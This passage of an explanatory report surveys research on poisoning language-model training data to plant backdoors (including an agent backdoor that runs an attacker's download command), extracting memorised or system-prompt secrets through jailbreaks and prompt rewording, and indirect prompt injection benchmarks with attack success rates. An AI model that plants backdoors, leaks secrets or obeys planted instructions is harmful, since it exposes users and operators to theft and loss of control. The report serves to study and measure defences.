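Souly and colleagues tested one other behaviour in pretraining, a switch from English to German when the trigger appears. To save computing time, they resumed training a half-trained open model, Pythia 6.9B, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, but runs that packed many poisoned examples into each training step needed more of them. The researchers think a model may need a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

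### Poison during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and outside contractors often write them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little when they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The attack that made the model switch to German needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass a success rate of 80%, whether the full set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model's weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

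*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar dose as a percentage. Poisoning 2% of the examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests (90 of 4,500) gave the attack a success rate above 90%.

### How clean training weakens a backdoor

A poisoned model usually goes through more training before anyone uses it. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. Three backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different rates depending on how the poison had been mixed into the data, but three cases were too few to explain why.

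Clean fine-tuning worked better. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia a larger set cut it almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot choose them so well.

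Other experiments had mixed results on whether backdoors survive further training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, training on clean human preference data switched off a backdoor planted in the previous training stage. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family survived safety training, particularly in the larger models. But they had installed those backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which someone who only posts text on the web could not do.

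Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned pretraining to a finished assistant. They showed how little poisoned data is needed to plant a simple behaviour, but not whether a user would ever encounter it.

### False medical claims

Confident but false medical advice, unlike gibberish, does not alert the user to a fault. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used for training, by adding false medical text written by AI. TechSpot reported that the text covered three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

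Corrupting 0.001% of the training data made harmful medical answers significantly more likely, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the work took place. That is one token in 100,000, about six times the share of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set. The attack needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. But Alber and colleagues measured the false material as a share of the data, and their result does not show whether a fixed number of false articles would do the same harm in a much larger training set.

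The most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores could pick a poisoned one. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls comprehensive expert screening of training data impractical and prohibitively expensive.

Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, this method caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. A hospital would also need to know how often the method flags sound advice, which this figure, its sensitivity, does not measure.

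### Whether planted text reaches the training set

In the pretraining experiments so far, researchers put poisoned text directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get it past the software that collects and filters web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get through if the attacker posted it in website comment sections.

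They posted nothing on real sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for language models, and replaced existing comments with their own in copies of those pages. They then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. The estimate has three parts:

- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments.
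- 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these three figures gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, so about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

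The estimate probably overstates the attacker's success rate. It counts every page with comments as open to the attack, but many sites require an account to post. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 pages with comments and found that 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If only those pages are open to the attack and they pass the filters as often as the others, the success rate falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempts rises to about 800,000. Spam protection would reduce the rate further.

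The target of 250 may also be too low for comments. It comes from Souly and colleagues' results with documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. No one has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect.

The type of poison also matters. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of them, while claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rephrasing would remove most of the poison behind the 250-document result, but a fluently written false claim has a good chance of surviving. Advertisements were useless for poisoning because they load only when a browser displays the page. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages.

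To see what surviving comments might do, researchers trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size.

| Model weights | Increase after pretraining | Increase after clean fine-tuning |
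|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Graf and colleagues found that pretraining produced about the same bias at every model size, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger models. Zhang and colleagues had found a consistent bias after fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion weights, so size alone probably does not explain the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 pairs of products and facts, while Graf and colleagues tested three pairs of companies, and the two teams used different training data and fine-tuning.

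### A backdoor that runs commands

The models in all of these experiments only produce text, but an agent can also act. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. This training had three stages: imitation of good answers, preference training, and practice on terminal tasks that software could check.

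The planted command would download a program from the attacker's server and run it, giving the attacker control of the user's machine. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, as in indirect prompt injection. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's ordinary request.

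The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent wrote the command. They mainly reported how often this happened at least once in 32 attempts at the same request. That rate is relevant to an attacker who can wait for many users and needs only one success. A single user making one attempt faces a lower rate. The table gives both rates in percent, measured after all three stages of clean training and averaged over three runs.

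| Model weights | File path, one attempt | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

In the largest model, the file path triggered the command in about half of single attempts, and the rare string did so in 1.8%. When each request was tried 32 times, the rare string succeeded at least once for 10.5% of requests. That figure would have been about 44% if every request had carried the same 1.8% risk, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests. Results also varied widely between runs. For the middle-sized model with the file path, the share of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

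These results come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. Sample conversations showing an agent responding to the trigger worked far less well. With the file path, they gave the largest model a 32-attempt success rate of only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training replaces a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned belief.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Without a trigger, they wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

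A dose of 0.1% is large, however. It corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, in the largest model with the rare string. Although this was still ten times Souly and colleagues' number, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison had a slightly lower rate, 0.8%, so the difference is probably noise. The file path might have worked better at this dose, but Hu and colleagues did not test it.

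The effect of model size also differed between the agent and comment experiments. After training on clean data, larger models kept more of the malicious-command behaviour in the agent experiment but less of the bias between companies in the comment experiment. The experiments tested different behaviours and used different fine-tuning, so neither trend is a safe guide to much larger models.

### What no experiment has tested

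The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite a model with 520 billion weights and 11 trillion training tokens. In that much data, 250 poisoned documents would make up about 0.000004% of the tokens. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the attack might still work at that scale, but no one has published a test. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain in the finished model.

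Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are all simple behaviours. A more worrying backdoor might make a coding assistant add a subtle flaw suited to each program it edits. Hu and colleagues did not test this kind of adaptive behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poison.

No published experiment has tracked poisoned data from a live website through a company's own crawler and filters into a commercial chatbot. Graf and colleagues tested one open set of filters, and companies may use stricter ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a wider test, in which researchers ran three published attacks and text from activist campaigns through filters from several open pipelines. Developers increasingly add a training stage on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poisoning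 is unknown.

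## Laboratory experiments on extracting private data

Researchers have tried to extract training text from models. The invented bank fine-tunes its chatbot on past customer conversations, so it needs to know how much of those conversations a stranger could recover. The answer depends partly on what counts as evidence that a model has memorised a piece of text.

### The exposure of a canary

A canary gives the cleanest measurement, because its inventor knows that the secret appears nowhere else. Suppose a researcher makes up a nine-digit account number, adds a sentence containing it to the training data and trains a model. Software then tries every possible nine-digit number in the same sentence and ranks the numbers by the probability the model assigns to them. In practice, researchers can score a sample and estimate the rank. The canary's exposure is

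exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion possible numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the model ranks the true number first, the exposure is 29.9 − log₂(1), or 29.9 bits, the highest possible value. If the model ranks it thousandth, the exposure is 29.9 − log₂(1,000), or about 19.9 bits. A number the model had never learned might easily fall in the middle of the ranking, where the exposure is 1 bit.

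Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. An attacker who tries numbers in the model's order would reach the thousandth-ranked one after 1,000 guesses, whereas trying them in random order would take about 500 million on average. But a model can rank a secret highly and still never write it in a conversation. Calculating exposure also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, so researchers who send canaries to live services have to search the answers for the secret.

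### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. The VaultGemma team used the usual test, which gives the model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether it produces exactly the next 50. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular text was in the training set, even if the model never reproduces it. Success can itself disclose private information. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) notes that anyone who can show that a patient's record helped to train a model for one disease has learned that the patient has the disease.

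A model can sometimes produce a training passage without having memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly without having seen that sum. The same can happen with common phrases. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes running every extraction test twice, once on training text and once on similar text that the model cannot have seen.

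The comparison used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, and tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When a match required only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation therefore came from the text being predictable. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the second figure was text that had in fact been in the training data.

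Memorised text may also be too improbable to extract. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so when p = 0.001, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance. Cooper and colleagues found passages that Llama 3.1 70B would produce only about once in 10²¹ attempts but had clearly memorised, judging by comparison with newer books by the same authors. By their test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of it word for word in 100,000 attempts.

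### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers extracted hundreds of word-for-word training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). They needed no access to the model's weights. A follow-up in 2022 found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when a passage appears more often in the data and when the prompt contains more of the text that came before it.

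Chatbots seemed harder to attack, because fine-tuning trains a model to answer questions instead of continuing whatever text it receives. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this with a simple, repetitive request that made ChatGPT output training text instead of responding as usual. Since OpenAI had not published the training data, they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection of web pages. The longest was just over 4,000 characters.

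### Email addresses and phone numbers

Maricato directly tested whether Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile, would leak personal details. The test used 500 documents from The Pile that contained a real email address or phone number. Maricato gave each model the text just before the address or number and took 32 continuations. Maricato then repeated the test using unrelated text instead, to rule out details that a model would produce after any text, such as a widely published address. A document counted as leaked only if the model gave the exact detail in the first test and not in the second.

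| Pythia model (weights) | Documents leaked |
|---|---|
| 410 million | 5.6% |
| 1 billion | 8.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 12.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 16.6% |

The largest model leaked 21.3% of the email addresses and 9.5% of the phone numbers. It leaked more when the surrounding text was code or markup (35.8%) than when it was prose (12.1%). Maricato attributes a similar gap in another test to repetition, since code is the most duplicated material in The Pile.

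In this test, the attacker already has the words that precede the secret. That is realistic for a standard form or an email signature, but less so for a private letter. Attackers can sometimes extract private data with much less information. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-J, an older open model, received sets of 5,000 prompts containing no personal details. On average, the replies to each set contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of one company's correspondence that was part of the model's training data.

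### Whole books

Books are useful for testing how long an extracted passage can be, because researchers can check every word against a published copy. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models for memorisation of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles, including the first Harry Potter novel, which it reproduced almost completely from the opening words.

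Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of book recovered | Cost of the repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
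| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of the models by safety. The novel was also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most of their runs still recovered 10% or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published after the models were trained, as expected if the other passages came from memory.

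These results show that a commercial chatbot can memorize very long passages and that its safeguards don't always stop it from reproducing them. They are weaker evidence about private data, because a famous novel appears on the web many times, in full and in quotation, while a customer's letter might appear once.

### Membership inference at scale

The strongest membership attacks compare the target model with many reference models, some trained on the text in question and some not. If the target predicts the text about as well as the models trained on it, the text was probably in its training set too. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

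They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that it rates a random text from the training set above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. The attack worked better when models trained on the same data more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

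Other researchers had reported scores of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less computation, but some popular test sets are flawed. In one of them, WikiMIA, the texts from inside and outside the training set describe events from different periods. Maricato found that a program that used only the words in each text, without querying a model, reached an AUC of 0.97. On a better-matched set, the same program scored 0.646, and none of Maricato's attacks on the model did significantly better.

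Yet researchers extracted real email addresses from the same Pythia models. The average accuracy of membership inference over thousands of texts can be close to chance even when a few of those texts leak completely. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it. A bank that tested its model only for membership inference could therefore miss the customers most at risk.

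### How much a model can store

Models' limited storage capacity helps explain why most training text is safe from extraction. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained about them was memorised. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Other methods give different figures for capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from an experiment with random labels. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size in all of this work, but the number of bits per weight depends on what the model has to store.

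Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. That is enough to hold at most a tiny fraction of the text word for word, and Morris and colleagues predict that membership inference on the average text will fail for most modern models. But a nine-digit number takes only about 30 bits, so 29 billion bits could in principle hold nearly a billion of them. Limited capacity therefore doesn't prevent a model from memorizing any particular customer's account number.

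### Secrets in system prompts

A secret in the system prompt can leak without memorisation. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, published by Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini in November 2026, tested 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, directed by a human researcher, then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code. A leak counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

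| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Leaked the code | 296 |
| Did not leak it | 50 |
| Could not be tested with text | 17 |

That is 82% of the full list, or 86% of the models that the agent could test. Most leaks took a single message. Simple techniques that the researchers had ready at the start produced 234 of the leaks, and the agent found another 59 while working alone for about five and a half hours. Successful requests often asked the model to rework the system prompt, for instance by translating it, instead of asking for the secret outright.

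In these percentages, a model counts as leaking if it revealed the code even once, however many attempts failed, so they don't measure the chance that a given attempt succeeds. The agent stopped testing each model after its first leak and concentrated on the rest, so the 50 that did not leak faced far more attempts than most of the others. Some 2,700 conversations in the last, human-directed stage produced only one new leak.

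Serpa and colleagues did not establish why some models did not leak the code. About half of the 50 that didn't are from OpenAI, and many of the others are recent models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked the code, for example, but Claude Opus 5 did not. Newer models were not always more resistant, though. GPT-5 did not leak the code, but the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. Developers may have trained the resistant models more thoroughly to put system prompts ahead of users' requests, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

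A model can refuse to state a secret and still leak it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but the researchers could still detect traces of the number in the models' other output. Two of the eight, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were also among the models that gave the full code to Serpa and colleagues' agent. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes a similar effect that lets an observer with a copy of the model test guesses at the secret. Serpa and colleagues counted only exact matches, so their count leaves out leaks of this kind.

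### What the defences left behind

Developers often remove duplicate documents before training because repetition increases memorisation. Maricato compared Pythia 2.8B with a version trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile. The ordinary model leaked the personal detail in 12.8% of the 500 documents and the deduplicated one in 14.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Deduplication may still help, since a test of 500 documents could easily miss an improvement of a few percentage points. The deduplicated data was also about a third smaller, and Pythia's developers trained both models for the same number of tokens, so the model trained on it went through its data about one and a half times. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that extra passes make training text easier to detect, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. Deduplication also misses an email address that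 appears at the bottom of a hundred different messages, because it removes only near-identical documents.

Another defence is to remove the personal details. Maricato cites 2023 experiments in which Nils Lukas and colleagues found that this reduced the exposure of personal details but also made the model less useful. Software also has to recognise a detail as personal before it can remove it, which is easy enough for a phone number but much harder for a description that only someone's neighbours would recognise. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recognising personal details, but it lowers the model's quality, as already seen in VaultGemma.

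Refusal training changes what a model will say but leaves much of what it has memorised intact. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed this with Llama 3.1 405B, which its developer released in versions from before and after this training. The earlier version readily reproduced passages from books, while the later one hardly did. After the researchers fine-tuned the later version on one novelist's work, it reproduced most of the memorised text, including text by other authors. GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words before such fine-tuning, but the longest passages from the fine-tuned commercial models exceeded 460 words.

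Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but this headline figure is disputed. They counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that such short runs occur by chance and that the detailed plot summaries used as prompts may give away some of the wording. Liu and colleagues found few chance matches when they compared the test books with unrelated books, but that comparison does not show how many matches a detailed summary would produce for a book the model had never seen.

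Their breakdown supports part of the objection. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine, and in one book, *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the text. Although the headline percentage is unreliable, refusal training clearly did not remove long passages from the weights.

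Output filters check a reply before the user sees it. Ahmed and colleagues encountered them in use but did not test them separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's service sometimes cut off replies with a notice about reciting copyrighted text, and the researchers found settings that mostly avoided this. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of a book but sometimes accepted the same request later. These safeguards made extraction slower and less complete, but the experiment does not show how much text each one blocked.

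A filter should do better when the operator knows exactly what to protect. Every leak that Serpa and colleagues counted contained the full code, so a program that searched each reply for those 16 characters would have blocked all of them. An attacker would presumably then ask the model to disguise the code, and such a filter cannot catch the faint traces found in unrelated output. For memorised data, the operator would first need a list of everything sensitive in the training set. Operators can also change how randomly the model picks its words, but this made little difference in Maricato's tests.

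### How much of it was sensitive

Very little of what researchers extracted in these experiments was secret. The novels were copyrighted, but anyone can buy them. Serpa and colleagues invented their 16-character code, and they note that a model might be less likely to reveal a real password or medical record than a meaningless string. But it might not be, and leaking the same code would be serious if it gave access to a customer database.

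The email addresses and phone numbers were real, but they came from public datasets. Maricato chose documents because they contained such details, so the 16.6% is a share of those documents, not of training text in general. An address in a model's output is also not always a leak. *On the Privacy of LLMs* notes that a model asked to complete a request to email someone will nearly always write something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. The researchers therefore counted only addresses they found in the training data.

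Personal details can still do harm after they have been published. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found birthdays, email addresses and home addresses particularly prone to leak from current models, and a chatbot that supplies them on request saves a stalker or fraudster some searching. The bank faces a different risk, because its customer conversations were never public. Researchers have good ethical reasons to avoid such data, so extraction rates measured on public text are only a rough guide to what would leak from a model fine-tuned on private records. These rates also exclude disclosures that need no extraction, such as those caused by software faults or users' mistakes.

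## Laboratory experiments on prompt injection and its defences

If a bank's chatbot can open a customer's statement and send messages, an instruction hidden in a payment reference might make the chatbot send the statement to a stranger, even if the model hasn't memorised it. Researchers measure this risk by planting such instructions and counting how often a model follows them. The rates for OpenAI's leading models fell sharply during 2026, but results depend so much on the setting and the number of attempts that a single percentage means little unless both are reported.

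### From typed commands to planted ones

VentureBeat credits the programmer Simon Willison with coining the term "prompt injection" in 2022. At first, attackers typed their instructions straight into an application. In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), Perez and Ribeiro studied attacks meant to make the application abandon its task or reveal its hidden instructions.

Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* that someone other than the user could carry out a prompt injection. They planted instructions in material that an application would later read, such as web pages and emails, and tested this on their own applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. The planted text could make an assistant draw personal details out of its user, or email the same instructions to the user's contacts. OpenAI now describes prompt injection to the public as a third party misleading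 an AI, and compares it to phishing.

### How a test works

To test indirect injection, researchers give a model an ordinary user task, such as summarising this month's payments, along with tools and some data. The data contains a hidden instruction to do something else, such as send money to the attacker's account. The researchers then apply a scoring rule to determine whether the attack succeeded.

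AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, has 97 user tasks in settings that include an office, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing these tasks with injected goals produces 629 security tests. After each test, software inspects the simulated accounts and files to see whether the attack achieved its goal. It also checks whether the model finished the user's task, because a model that ignored all outside text would resist every attack but be of little use.

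The same model can get very different scores on different tests. Some researchers try one fixed piece of text once, while others let an attacker revise the text after each failure. They may test the model alone or with the filters and monitors that surround it in the finished product. They may also report either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

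The injected goal determines which security property a test covers. An unauthorised payment tests integrity, and a password sent to a stranger tests confidentiality. For availability, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists loops of expensive tool requests and "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the operator's bill.

Attacks that trigger payments or steal files are easy to score, because software can check for the transfer or the outgoing message. Attacks that slant a summary are harder to score, because the model takes no forbidden action and someone has to judge the text. A low success rate for payment attacks is therefore weak evidence of how often planted text can mislead a reader.

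### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose an attack on the bank's chatbot works 1% of the time, and a criminal can keep sending small payments with new reference lines. The formula for repeated extraction attempts applies here too. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the bank would need a chatbot that fails no more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

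Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, as before. But after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has still succeeded in only one, so the rate is 1%, not 63%. The formula overstates the average chance of success whenever some scenarios are easier to attack than others. It also tends to overstate it when the attacker repeats the same text, because a model that has refused the text once will often refuse it again. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

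In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

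### An email challenge with no winner

Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and tried to make it leak a secret. Its instructions prohibited it from revealing passwords, changing its own files, running commands or sending data elsewhere in response to anything in an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret.

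The 6,000 failures would suggest a success rate of at most about 0.05% per attempt if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, but they probably weren't, since many people will have tried similar ideas. The result still contrasts strongly with the graphical-interface test of the same model. The two tests differed in their attackers, their goals and what the model could do, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the contrast. The strict instructions may have helped, but an assistant that has to act on requests in its owner's email could not follow them all.

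The challenge also did some damage without a successful injection. Willison notes that it used $500 worth of tokens and that the volume of incoming mail led Google to suspend the assistant's account. A score based only on whether the secret leaked would not include the cost or the loss of service.

### Results for OpenAI's models

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. In one comparison, OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of a public indirect prompt injection contest, using scenarios excluded from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers had succeeded in 13%. A model that withstands human testers may therefore still be vulnerable to an automated attacker.

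OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests. Sol's result for direct attacks comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. All figures in the table are failure rates, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
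| Direct attacks by GPT-Red, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's indirect attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Obeying instructions planted on a message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra did better than Sol on every test. It failed in only 0.21% of attempts by GPT-Red, but the attack success rate over 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark was 8.5%. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems and runs public contests in attacking them. Its benchmark consists of 1,810 attacks from contests in the first months of 2026. They target agents that write code, operate a computer or call other tools, and their goals include stealing data, destroying it and making unauthorised payments.

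The formula for repeated attempts allows a rough comparison of the two indirect tests. If attempts were independent, Sol's failure rate against GPT-Red would give an attacker at least one success in 15 attempts about 44% of the time, compared with the 27.0% measured in the Gray Swan test. For Astra, the same calculation gives about 3%, compared with the measured 8.5%. The improvement from Sol to Astra therefore looks larger against GPT-Red's attacks than against Gray Swan's.

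One possible reason is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, which may make a model especially good at resisting GPT-Red's style of attack. The Gray Swan attacks came from outside and were probably less familiar. But they were written before Astra's release and could not be tailored to it, so someone who studied Astra might do better than 8.5%.

In the message-board test, an agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information, approve access it should have refused, or promise favours. A model can therefore obey fewer than 4% of the attacks in one test and about half in another, but Sol's 52% is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in ordinary use, because OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. Astra still engaged with the board in 27% of runs, but OpenAI observed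 none of the harmful actions it was looking for.

Models in the same family can also differ considerably. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a result equivalent to a failure rate of 2.87%. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, GPT-6 Sol is about 14 times as likely as Astra to obey an indirect attack. In the GPT-5.6 family, TechRepublic gives failure rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, both slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These rates are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that an attacker will break into a real product.

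### Why the companies' scores can't be ranked

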